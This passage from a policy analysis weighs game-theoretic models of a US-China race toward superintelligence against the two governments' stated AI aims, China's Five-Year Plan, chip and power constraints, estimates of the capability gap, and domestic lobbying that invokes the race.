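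They concede that racing may be warranted against a rival that is certain to race, but they think no rival is certain to, and that each country's choice influences the other's. The simple games assume no such influence. It matters even with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to their opponents: 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for a joint race and 0 for restraint alone. Even if China were certain to race against an accelerating United States, American restraint would be the better choice if it made the chance of Chinese restraint greater than two-thirds. Setting an example probably wouldn't make Chinese restraint that likely, but a negotiated agreement might.

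Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also arrive at the stag hunt, but by a different argument. One country's use of an AI model doesn't stop another from using it, although the owner can shut people out, as OpenAI did with Chinese users. They conclude that the two countries would gain more by cooperating on trade, governance and the prevention of dangerous mistakes than by working alone. That conclusion is plausible for commercial AI. But being able to share a good doesn't determine how governments rank the outcomes of a race, and a military lead is valuable only because the other side lacks it.

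An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, goes further, arguing that because copying a model costs almost nothing, the leader could share each new model with its rival, and neither would have to race or give up the benefits of AI. Sharing would also give away the leader's advantage, so the idea would appeal only to a leader that feared the race more than it valued being ahead.

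### Disbelief and cheating

The argument for restraint persuades only leaders who believe in the danger. A leader can believe both that superintelligence would win wars and that engineers will keep it under control. A government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%, and considers catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, is in a prisoner's dilemma by the forum post's rule. The post replies that most decision-makers take the risk seriously, and notes that Amodei and Musk have put it at 10% or more, but both men run companies rather than countries. The post mentions that Xi Jinping referred to "loss of control" in a speech, but acknowledges that an outsider can't easily tell what this means.

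The other worry is that a country would cheat on an agreement. The post quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that no arms control agreement would hold near superintelligence because the temptation to rush to build it would be too strong. It also quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who points out that a country can build nuclear weapons and keep them for retaliation. But if superintelligence is as powerful as people fear, building it and using it are the same act, so a country that had kept its promise not to build it would have nothing to retaliate with. Even in a trust dilemma, neither country can be sure that the other shares its preferences, and being wrong could be fatal.

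Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, formally model this worry with two firms, though they say the model may also apply to countries. Each firm can permanently stop development at any time, and the chance of a disaster that ruins both depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, neither goes beyond a certain point. If news of a stop travels very slowly, racing until disaster strikes is also an equilibrium, because a firm that stops can't expect its rival to follow in time. When detection is fairly quick, the race always ends, but each firm would rather be the second to stop.

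They then study a case where each firm suspects its rival of being a fanatic who never stops, and where the risk is high enough from the outset that a rational firm would stop if its rival did. If the suspicion is strong, disaster is certain in every equilibrium, even when both firms are rational. With middling trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria, and with high trust two rational firms almost never race for ever. Quicker detection can even do harm at middling trust, because each side loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. For the United States and China, this means that a widespread belief in each capital that the other is bent on domination could be enough to produce the race, even if the belief is false.

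Checking compliance would help, but Katzke and Futerman accept that it is often difficult. They draw on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argued that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to help an enemy. The problem is worst when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is already widespread. Katzke and Futerman think this rules out a treaty on AI in general but not one on superintelligence, which would need the very largest data centres and which no economy yet depends on. This is probably the weakest step in their argument, because the companies most likely to build superintelligence use the same data centres to train the models they sell. An inspector would have to find the data centre and also judge how capable the model being trained there might become.

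Others are more optimistic. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. In a trust dilemma, restraint is rational only if each state expects the other to comply. In a sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on development. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, but making the brakes enforceable is most of the difficulty.

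How much detection is needed also depends on how dangerous the technology is. In Fudenberg and Koh's later model, firms hide new AI models until release. Moderate risk sustains a slower pace only if the delay before release is short, but a high enough risk sustains it however long the delay.

### Whether a close race favours a truce

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 was a reason to cooperate, although many Americans concluded that the country had to race harder. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, against an opponent at the starting line, might sensibly run, but two runners who start level should call the race off if they can. Similarly, a country that expects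 to win may want to race, but at parity it has to take the possibility of losing seriously and, if it is averse to risk, should prefer a truce.

They consider the objection that leads in AI may compound, so that each step ahead is worth more than the one before. They answer that extra effort is then worth least when the two sides are level, and that the rival can match it anyway. The first point seems hasty. If leads compound, a small early lead is worth more than it looks because it will grow, so a government that thinks ahead might compete hardest for it at the start.

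Their main argument compares a race with a truce that both sides keep, but doesn't show that either side would keep it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, competing teams choose separately, and a team that knows its rival is close behind gives up more safety. The two results are compatible. When the two sides are level, a truce can be most valuable and also most tempting to break, because a small burst of speed is then most likely to change who wins.

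Goldstein and Salib propose a joint American and Chinese laboratory, with equal shares and equal control, that would stay at the frontier so that both countries got the most powerful systems together. Such a laboratory is hard to imagine when one country is ahead. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, October 2026) addresses this unequal case. It argues that China will not accept a deal on pacing that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to use the threat of "throttling" as a bargaining chip to get a mutual deal.

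### A leader and a follower

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model unequal positions directly. They are mostly philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium. In their model a leader and a follower each choose once whether to race or to pause, and five quantities determine what happens:

- Δ is the **capability gap**, which is zero at parity.
- *W* is the **winner's advantage**, from 0 to 1. A country that wins safely scores 1, and a country that loses to a safe winner scores 1 − *W*.
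- *C* is the **cost of catastrophe**. If the winner loses control of its system, both countries score −*C*.
- σ is **technological uncertainty**. The larger it is, the less the gap determines who wins.
- *s* is the **safety level**, the chance that a winner's system is safe. It is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability *P* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the gap between them. With σ at 0.1, the leader's chance of winning is 50% at parity, 73% with a gap of 0.1 and 88% with a gap of 0.2. A country that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^*B*, where *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. Here *B* is 1.5, so its odds are multiplied by about 4.5. At parity, this raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

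Each country has two thresholds for *C*, one for each choice its rival might make, and prefers to pause when *C* is above the one that applies. The numbers below use *W* = 1, *s* = 0.85 and σ = 0.1.

| Who pauses, and when | Threshold for *C* | At parity | Gap of 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader, if the follower pauses | *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1 | 1.59 | below 0 |
| Leader, if the follower races | *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1 | 8.86 | 1.35 |
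| Follower, if the leader pauses | *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *P* − 1 | 1.59 | 3.56 |
| Follower, if the leader races | *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (e^*B* − 1) × *P* − 1 | 8.86 | 16.4 |

With *W* at 1, defeat scores 0 and victory scores 1, so a *C* of 0 means catastrophe is no worse than defeat. A *C* of 1.6 means catastrophe is worse than defeat by 1.6 times the difference between defeat and victory.

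At parity, both countries race if *C* is below about 1.6, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *C* is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, they are in a trust dilemma, where each should pause only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to pause too. The probability required falls quickly as *C* rises, from 79% when *C* is 2 to 31% when *C* is 4.

With a gap of 0.2, both race if *C* is below about 1.35. Between 1.35 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". The leader can be careful because it still wins 62% of the time. The follower races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The overall risk of catastrophe is then about 6%, compared with 15% if both race. Above 3.6, both pause, and no trust is needed because the leader would pause even if the follower raced.

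Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to sprint peaks when the countries are level, but their formulas give a less tidy picture:

| Gap | Leader's chance at equal pace | Both race | What happens next | Both pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | *C* below 1.6 | Trust decides, 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | *C* below 2.8 | Trust decides, 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | *C* below 1.35 | Leader pauses and follower races, 1.35 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

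The range in which a race is the only equilibrium is widest at a gap of about 0.13, where it extends to a *C* of 3.1, roughly twice the figure for parity. At that gap, the follower won't accept a careful contest it would probably lose, and the leader isn't far enough ahead to stay careful while the follower sprints. So a modest lead is the worst position for restraint in this model, worse than a tie. This gives some support to Goldstein and Salib's case against the view that closeness makes a race inevitable, though at parity the two countries would still need to trust each other.

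A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If *W* falls to 0.7, the two thresholds at parity drop to 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty about who will win also helps. With σ at 0.2 and *W* back at 1, the thresholds are 0.8 and 2.2.

### A pause that somebody still wins

When both countries "pause" in the model, one of them still gets superintelligence, with the same probabilities as if both had raced, but its system is certain to be safe. The choice is therefore between a careless race and a perfectly careful one, although Roussel and colleagues present the model as a case for a moratorium.

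A real halt gives different results. Suppose that if both countries halt, nobody builds superintelligence and each scores 0.5, halfway between victory and defeat, while a country that halts alone is sure to lose. With the other numbers unchanged, halting is the better response to a halted rival when *C* is above about 2.3. But racing is the better response to a racing rival however large *C* is because, as in Tan's "suicide region", the danger exists whether or not the second country races too. There is no longer a range in which both countries pause without needing trust, and above about 2.3 the game is a trust dilemma.

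A real halt also changes which country is more reluctant. In the KU Leuven model, the leader is more willing to pause because it loses little of its lead by being careful. In a real halt, a leader with an 88% chance of winning gives up a likely victory. If *C* is below about 1.7, it prefers a joint race to a joint halt, so for the leader the game is deadlock. The follower prefers a joint halt at any *C*, since it would probably lose the race. On these numbers, China, as the follower, should like a real halt more than the United States does. It should dislike a "careful" race that leaves it second, which fits Salib's view of what China would refuse. However, the score of 0.5 for a halt is invented, and a halt that locked in an American lead in chips and existing models would be worth less than that to China.

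The 15% risk is also an assumption. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys, including one in which between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The surveys give some indication of how worried researchers are, but inferring a 15% risk from racing is a judgement. The same number also sets both how dangerous racing is in the model and how much speed it adds. If it falls to 5%, the thresholds at parity move from 1.6 and 8.9 to 2.9 and 5.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ partly as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one country always builds it, so the model doesn't cover the case where both race and neither succeeds.

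They also argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, which would make a moratorium more likely. (Two of the seven work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for it.) Their evidence includes open letters, American opinion polls, and the Bletchley Park safety summit and President Biden's executive order on AI, both from 2023. Most of this shows what Western researchers and voters think, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The group is more cautious in its newsletter. *The Selfish Moratorium* (Chair Ethics and AI, KU Leuven) treats whether the conditions for a moratorium currently hold as a separate question.

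### What each government would have to believe

Choosing between these games requires four facts about the beliefs of each government, and none of them is a fact about AI itself.

- **What a halt is worth compared with winning.** A government that wants only to be secure gains little from victory if its rival has really stopped, so it is in a trust dilemma even when the risk is small. A government that wants primacy may be in a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock at the same level of risk.
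- **How catastrophe compares with defeat.** If leaders regard domination by the rival as no better than extinction, *C* is close to zero, and the KU Leuven model predicts a race both at parity and with a gap of 0.2.
- **How much of the danger comes from hurrying.** A government that expects AI to be equally safe at any speed has no safety reason to slow down, and one that expects it to be equally dangerous at any speed has no reason to prefer a careful race to a careless one. Only a real halt would help.
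- **What it thinks the rival believes.** This includes whether the rival is rational, how soon cheating would come to light, and who is ahead. As in the RAND model, a shared preference for restraint helps only if each side knows of it.

A government might race in either dilemma, so its racing doesn't show which one it believes it is in. We could learn more from how it responds to good evidence that its rival has slowed down. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma it would keep racing, whereas in a trust dilemma it would slow down too. A government in a trust dilemma should also be willing to accept intrusive inspections of its own laboratories, because it gains if its rival believes it has slowed down.

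## What Washington and Beijing each want from AI, and what limits them

In the models in the last two sections, both countries aim to reach AGI or superintelligence first. Neither government has described its aim quite like that. American officials have used "winning" to mean at least two things, and China specialists disagree about whether Beijing is trying to reach AGI at all.

### What Washington means by winning

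The main official statement of US aims is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, which three senior officials signed in July 2025. In their introduction, they describe a race for "global dominance" and predict that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap the economic and military benefits. Two pages later, the plan states a different aim, that America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world.

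A country could have the best model but few foreign customers, or supply most of the world with models that come second in tests. The officials compare the contest to the space race, but the moon landing was a single event, while market share can rise and fall indefinitely.

Many of the plan's proposals serve the commercial aim, such as speeding up the adoption of AI by hospitals and other large organisations, and supporting open-weight models, which the officials think could become global standards. An executive order from the same month, listed on the White House's *AI Action Plan* web page, promotes exports of the American "technology stack" of chips, models and applications. Other proposals, such as gathering intelligence on advanced AI projects abroad, would also suit a race to AGI.

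Officials were more specific when they spoke in public. In September 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said "the metric is market share" for winning, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, told MeriTalk that it would be a win if American technology made up, say, 80% of the world's computing power in five years. Sacks also called AGI overhyped in August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, which suggests he did not see reaching it as the goal of the race.

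What counts as a hostile move depends partly on a country's aim. At the event where Krishnan spoke, Amodei argued that selling American chips to China was self-defeating because the chips could improve Chinese models. Krishnan answered that the sales would take revenue from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and slow their progress. Selling chips to China may be a way of competing if the aim is market share, but it helps the rival if the aim is to reach AGI first.

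The prospect of AGI still strongly influences American thinking. According to an article in The Wire China, the Biden administration built its chip controls partly to secure a lead in AGI, and America's leading labs are openly trying to build it. On the Brookings podcast in June 2026, Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the institution, said the labs' race against each other to AGI was driving their enormous spending. R. David Edelman of MIT, a former White House official, said on the same programme that talk of a race with China was mostly an after-the-fact justification for American policy.

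Sacks's reaction to Kimi K3, a Chinese model, fits Edelman's view. "This is how you lose the AI race," Sacks wrote in July 2026, as quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He cited the model's strong benchmark results and blamed bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. In under a year, the measure of the race had changed from market share to test scores, but the recommended policy was still less regulation.

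### What China's Five-Year Plan contains

China's legislature adopted the country's plan for 2026 to 2030 in March 2026. The first chapter of the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, translated into English by EUCLERA, describes weak demand at home, pressure on jobs and incomes, population changes that strain the economy, and continuing risks from property and local government debt. The plan calls economic development the "central task", and its first core principle is the Communist Party's leadership of everything.

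Planners expect AI to help with much of this. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan. Most of the AI passages are about using it in factories, schools, hospitals and elderly care, under a programme called "AI+".

General AI comes up in chapter 12, which deals with computing power, algorithms and data. One sentence encourages work on several technologies, including AI agents and "embodied" AI, which acts in the physical world through robots and other machines, and ends with "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The next sentence promotes general-purpose large language models alongside models for particular industries. The wording on general AI is weaker than elsewhere in the plan. Officials will "fully implement" AI+ but only explore paths to general AI, and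 they promise only feasibility studies for the very large computing clusters that an American lab would regard as the first requirement.

The plan also calls for hardware and software that China controls itself, and for the "strategic initiative" in fierce international competition. According to Janes, its military chapters prioritise "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and autonomous systems. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, also writing for DigiChina, finds the plan more concerned with security than the previous one, which predates the American chip controls of 2022.

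Chorzempa sees "striking similarities" between this plan and the American one. Both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, aim to speed up its development and spread, and favour open-source models. Chorzempa thinks the two governments differ most over the role of the state. These similarities make the contrast between an America obsessed with AGI and a practical China too simple. The sharpest contrast is between American labs and the Chinese government, and many commentators compare those two without saying so.

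### Whether "general AI" means AGI

The Chinese term in the plan is *tongyong rengong zhineng*, literally "general-use artificial intelligence". It is the usual Chinese name for AGI, but it can also mean AI useful for many purposes. Johanna Costigan, an editor of the DigiChina forum, prefers the second reading. She points out that American definitions of AGI usually stress human-like intelligence, while the Chinese term stresses the range of uses.

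The best evidence for the first reading is that the next sentence uses a separate term, *tongyong da moxing*, for general-purpose large models, as Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. The planners would hardly have needed both terms if they had only meant versatile models of the kind that already exist. Qian thinks "general-purpose AI" was a safe translation when Beijing used the term in 2017 but is no longer safe in 2026. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

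Qian is probably right that the phrase refers to something beyond today's models, but it is a low priority for Beijing in either translation. The plan devotes only half a sentence to exploring it. Qian, who translates the phrase as AGI, says AGI is missing from the plan's executive summary and calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled." Costigan notes that the government's 2026 work report, which sets the agenda for a single year, also left the term out.

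### The dispute over Beijing's ambitions

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in September 2025 that China did not appear to be racing to AGI. They wrote that most of its influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, that its leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that there was no sign of a major investment in anything like a Manhattan Project. The article predates the Five-Year Plan, so its point about national targets needs a small correction, but the plan does not include such an investment either.

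Chan calls the Chinese government "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that officials think AI will transform the economy but do not organise policy around one decisive breakthrough.

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, in October 2025, makes the opposite case. It argues that the Party treats advanced research and the spread of AI through the economy as two main parts of one strategy. This is a fair objection to inferring from China's interest in factories that it has no interest in AGI.

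The evidence that AGI is a top national priority is mixed, and the evidence from national policy in 2025 is the weakest. The foundation cites an industry ministry meeting about "general large models", a term that the 2026 plan keeps separate from AGI. It also cites the document that launched AI+, but the passages it quotes are about AI agents, models for scientific research and companies built around AI, and it calls some of these capabilities "AGI-adjacent". Its account of 2017 is also unclear, because it quotes that year's national AI plan using the Chinese term for general AI but later says that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using it.

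Local policy is better evidence, though its language is also loose. Beijing's city government issued measures on general AI in 2023, and Anhui province wrote a three-year plan. Chan's newsletter, High Capacity, notes that the Beijing measures use "AI" and "AGI" almost interchangeably and mostly offer the usual support for computing, data and applications.

The strongest item on the foundation's list is probably the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with city and national backing. Its task is to build agents with the core mental abilities of humans, which is AGI by most definitions. Some local language has also made its way into national policy. The city of Beijing's 2023 measures included exploring new paths to AGI through embodied and brain-inspired systems, and three years later the national plan had a very similar phrase next to embodied AI.

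Qian describes a movement of this kind that started among scientists and is gradually gaining influence among top leaders. One of these scientists, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, in April 2025. Many of them believe that general intelligence needs a body. They imagine a loop in which a model perceives its surroundings, predicts how an action will change them, acts through a robot and learns from the result. Leading American labs expect a faster loop, in which AI writes the code and does the research for its own successor.

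Qian suspects that the chip shortage has shaped this theory. If developing AGI depends on robots and factories, China's manufacturing strength matters more and its lack of computing power matters less. The theory also makes Chinese spending hard to interpret, because a ministry may fund a robotics project to offset a shrinking workforce while the scientist who receives the grant considers the work AGI research.

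Chinese labs also don't need to believe in the American route to follow it. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported in September 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. By February 2026, AI was generating 80% of the new code at MiniMax, which its Chinese peers consider purely commercial. Neither used the American term for this, "recursive self-improvement", or its Chinese equivalent, though the institute called its system a "self-evolving closed loop". Qian concludes that counting mentions of AGI in speeches and plans is a poor way to measure China's progress or determination.

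Some Chinese executives say they want AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called it a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. The Jamestown analysis treats this as a sign of what the Party-state believes, but that inference goes beyond the evidence. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that neither government knew much about what DeepSeek had achieved before the lab became famous in January 2025. If so, the state was not directing China's most celebrated lab very closely, although it can intervene when it wants to.

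The evidence suggests that the Chinese government wants to lead in AI and is keeping AGI open as an option, but has not yet funded a race to build it. The lack of a central computing effort should count for more than the wording of a plan, because computing clusters are expensive to build. A public plan would not mention a secret project, but Katzke and Futerman's argument that construction and power use would reveal an American project also applies to a Chinese one.

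### Chips, power, people and politics

China might be holding back from an AGI race by choice or because it lacks the resources. Its tightest limit is chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, published in 2026, says that American export controls and a shortage of money make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to match American ones in computing power. They compensate by making models more efficient, for instance by storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory.

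China's government is trying to waste less of the country's computing capacity. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium says in the DigiChina forum that local governments built data centres to meet targets, often without enough demand or power for them. Many state bodies also run their own small data centres, so cloud use is only about 28% in China, against roughly 60% in the United States. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a report from Shanghai's summer AI conference, finds that the limits on computing are real but the industry is working around them.

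Beijing has chosen to bear some of the chip shortage. After Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, Beijing restricted imports to protect its own chipmakers. Graylin wrote in spring 2026 that China had not bought any, based on remarks from the US commerce secretary. A government that expected AGI soon, and thought the first country to reach it would dominate permanently, would surely have bought the chips. Beijing may still want to win a longer contest in which it makes its own chips.

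For the United States, electricity is a more serious constraint than chips. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) reports that China has twice the energy capacity of the United States. Edelman told the Brookings podcast that new American power supplies wait a very long time to connect to the grid, and that companies have announced far more data centres than are on track to be completed. He thought America's deep capital markets might help it catch up. China has plentiful power but less money than the United States.

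Both countries draw on Chinese-born AI talent, and either could lose it. Half of the world's top AI researchers in 2025 were born in China, which is why Yu calls talent the country's "ultimate trump card," but many of them work in American labs. China also has trouble turning research into products. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University told DigiChina that a much larger share of breakthroughs in China than in America comes from state universities and institutes rather than companies.

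Politics limits both countries in different ways. Many Americans don't want data centres nearby, and Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a moratorium on building them. Sacks warned in January 2026 that 1,200 state laws on AI could make America lose the race (Fortune, 2026). In a Stanford poll he discussed that month, 83% of Chinese respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans (Shortform, 2026). That 44-point gap is too large to be explained only by people in a one-party state being careful about what they tell pollsters, though that may be part of it.

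The Chinese government reviews models before their public release, and its censorship rules restrict their output. Graylin cites this regulation to dispute the claim that China won't slow down if America does. The regulation only partly rebuts that claim, because a state can control a model's political output while letting its makers improve it as fast as they can.

### How far apart the best models are

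Estimates of the American lead in 2026 vary widely. In January, Sacks put it at six months in models, two years in chips and five years in chipmaking equipment. In spring, Graylin wrote that the gap in models had shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. On the Brookings podcast in June, Edelman said the lead was three, six or 18 months, depending on whom you ask.

None of these estimates comes with a method. One way to measure the gap would be to count the months between an American model first reaching a given test score and a Chinese model matching it, and to repeat this for many tests. The result would still depend on the choice of tests and would leave out unreleased models.

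The closest thing to a measurement of the gap is the Frontend Code Arena, a ranking in which people compare two models' attempts at building a web page or app and vote for the better one. In July 2026 Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top it. Kimi K3 also scored at or near the frontier on other benchmarks, according to Axios. The gap among public models had therefore closed by then for one practical skill, but the ranking doesn't show how many months behind China was in other areas.

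Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported "distillation", in which another developer trains a model on their models' outputs. Brookings considers distillation only part of how China keeps up, because Chinese labs also publish real innovations. But to the extent that Chinese labs learn from American models, an American slowdown would slow China too. Johnson's warning that a moratorium would make America lose its edge doesn't account for this.

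In the KU Leuven model, a modest lead made restraint less likely than either a tie or a large lead did. Estimates of the gap between the United States and China run from two months to 18, so nobody can say confidently which of the three cases applies.

### What different aims do to the payoffs

Some of these differences fit into the RAND model. In the earlier example, reaching AGI first was worth 100, the added risk from hurrying subtracted 10, and speeding up against a careful rival raised a country's chance of being first by 20 percentage points. Speeding up therefore made sense only if coming first was worth at least 50 more than coming second.

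China's interest in diffusion makes second place more attractive, but its interest in self-reliance makes it less attractive, because China would then depend on a supplier that has already cut it off from advanced chips. If second place is worth 60 to Beijing, the gain from speeding up is 8, which is less than the added risk, and China is in a trust dilemma. If second place is worth 40, the gain is 12, which is more than the added risk, and China is in a prisoner's dilemma. So knowing that Beijing cares about diffusion isn't enough to tell which game it is in. American export controls make it harder for China to race but also give it more reason to do so.

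A shortage of chips can make China look restrained even if it wants the same thing as the United States. In the RAND model, if hurrying barely improves a country's chance of winning, a modest added risk is enough to make it hold back when its rival also holds back. A better supply of chips would end this kind of restraint, but it would not change the mind of a government that preferred diffusion.

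The scarcity of chips also affects what China earns before AGI arrives, because a chip training an enormous model cannot serve a hospital or a factory at the same time. This is a reason, missing from the RAND model, why a careful country might earn more in the meantime than one that hurries.

The US payoffs depend on what its government means by winning. If it means reaching AGI first, the race has a last round, and second place may be worth little. If it means gaining market share, the contest has no set end, so each country can keep responding to the other's moves, which makes agreements easier to enforce. But shares always add up to 100%, so a joint slowdown that left them unchanged would benefit the two countries only by saving money and reducing risk. If winning means dominance for its own sake, China's progress counts as an American loss even when it does no harm to Americans.

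Whether China appears to be racing also depends on which of the two aims is assumed. Giving away good models and putting AI in every factory looks like restraint if the race is to AGI, but it is aggressive competition if the contest is for market share. American officials who switch between the two aims can always describe China as racing.

Graylin compares the mismatch to a stag hunt in which the stag is superintelligence, which America pursues, and the hares are practical uses of AI, which China collects. The analogy fails because a lone hunter can't catch a stag, whereas one country might well build superintelligence by itself.

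The two countries' aims could still converge. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold. Signs that China had joined the race would include funding for very large computing clusters instead of feasibility studies, a target date for AGI, and an end to the publication of its best models. A stronger sign would be Beijing moving chips from ordinary users to one or two labs, or letting those labs buy as many Nvidia chips as they could get. Qian also advises watching how much of their own research Chinese labs automate, whatever they call it.

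Washington could also move towards Beijing's position if it measured success by how widely Americans use AI and reacted more calmly when a Chinese model topped a ranking. The response to Kimi K3 suggests that this had not happened by July 2026. The two countries' aims are already much alike in military AI. China's plan prioritises AI in warfare, and under the American plan, defence and intelligence officials must keep comparing their own use of AI with that of rival security services. A model in which both sides want the same thing is therefore more realistic for military AI than for the rest of the competition.

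## Companies and officials as players inside each country

Presidents, legislators, ministries, armies and companies in the United States and China want different things, and each country's behaviour depends on which of them prevail. The two-country game leaves out these differences by treating each country as a single player with one set of preferences. A country can end up racing even if its leader would rather hold back.

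### Bargaining at two tables

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), by the political scientist Robert Putnam, gives the standard account of this problem. It describes a national leader as sitting at two tables at once, with foreign leaders at one and legislators, agencies, interest groups and advisers at the other. A move that makes sense at one table may be foolish at the other, and a deal made abroad also needs domestic support.

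Putnam uses the term "win-set" for all the foreign deals that would get enough support at home. Two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap. The support can come from groups other than voters. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special say over a naval treaty. A formal AI treaty would need the votes of 67 US senators, and even an informal deal would need companies to comply and Congress not to undo it. Speaker Johnson's rejection of a moratorium suggests that the American win-set is small. China's is harder to see, but Chinese leaders also depend on ministries, provinces and companies to carry out their promises.

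In the prisoner's dilemma, a country breaks its word because it gains by doing so. Putnam calls this voluntary defection and contrasts it with involuntary defection, where a leader means to keep a promise but can't get enough support at home. The threat of retaliation deters only voluntary defection. Suppose each government has a 10% chance every year of losing the power to deliver, perhaps after an election. The chance that at least one of them fails in a given year is 19%. If any breach sets off a permanent race, restraint lasts about five years on average, even if neither leader ever wants to cheat. Restraint would last longer under a more forgiving rule, but that rule would also do less to deter deliberate cheating, and a rival often can't tell whether a breach was deliberate.

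Divisions at home can also help governments reach international agreements. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, Japan to aim for faster growth and the United States to lift its controls on oil prices. Putnam found that each government contained a faction that already wanted its country's policy but was too weak to get it adopted without foreign pressure.

An American official who wanted limits on AI might likewise welcome a Chinese demand for them. For now, though, Chinese support looks more like a liability in Washington. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI rules alongside two Chinese scientists in 2026, conservatives complained of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

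### Agencies and contractors in earlier arms races

Research on arms races has long distinguished threats from abroad from internal causes, such as domestic interests that push a state to buy more weapons than its safety requires. In Richardson's equation, the internal causes are part of the constant term.

The Independent Institute, an American think tank, summarises older findings about US defence contracts. Members of Congress had little control over which company won a main contract but a lot of influence over the subcontracts, which made up about half of the business. Donations to political committees also affected a weapons firm's share of government contracts. A legislator has a reason to support a missile that is partly built in their district, whatever the Soviet Union is doing.

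Agencies can also exaggerate the threat. In the late 1950s the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, produced some of the most alarming estimates of the Soviet arsenal. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the resulting "missile gap" in 1960, but satellite photographs soon showed that the United States had more missiles. Rendall and colleagues liken such cases to the technology industry's lobbying on China, since both involve groups with privileged information and a stake in competition. They acknowledge that some of the people making these claims believe them.

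### How American companies used the race with China

The most detailed study of this lobbying is *When the Chips Are Down*, an unpublished paper from April 2026 by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. It traces how technology companies invoked a race with China to argue for military partnerships, export controls and lighter regulation. The Transformer article draws heavily on the paper. One of the paper's authors wrote the article and another edits Transformer, so the two aren't independent evidence. The table gives some of the article's examples.

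| Who | What they wanted | How China came into it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook, 2018 | Freedom to develop facial recognition | Restrictions would put America behind Chinese competitors |
| Scale AI | More military spending on AI | The country that adopts AI fastest in war will win |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports | China could overtake America if it built powerful AI first |
| Nvidia | Freedom to sell chips abroad | America wins by spreading its technology |
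| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, 2024 | Defeat of a California safety bill | The bill would "let China take the lead on AI" |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules | China comes up in every proposal |

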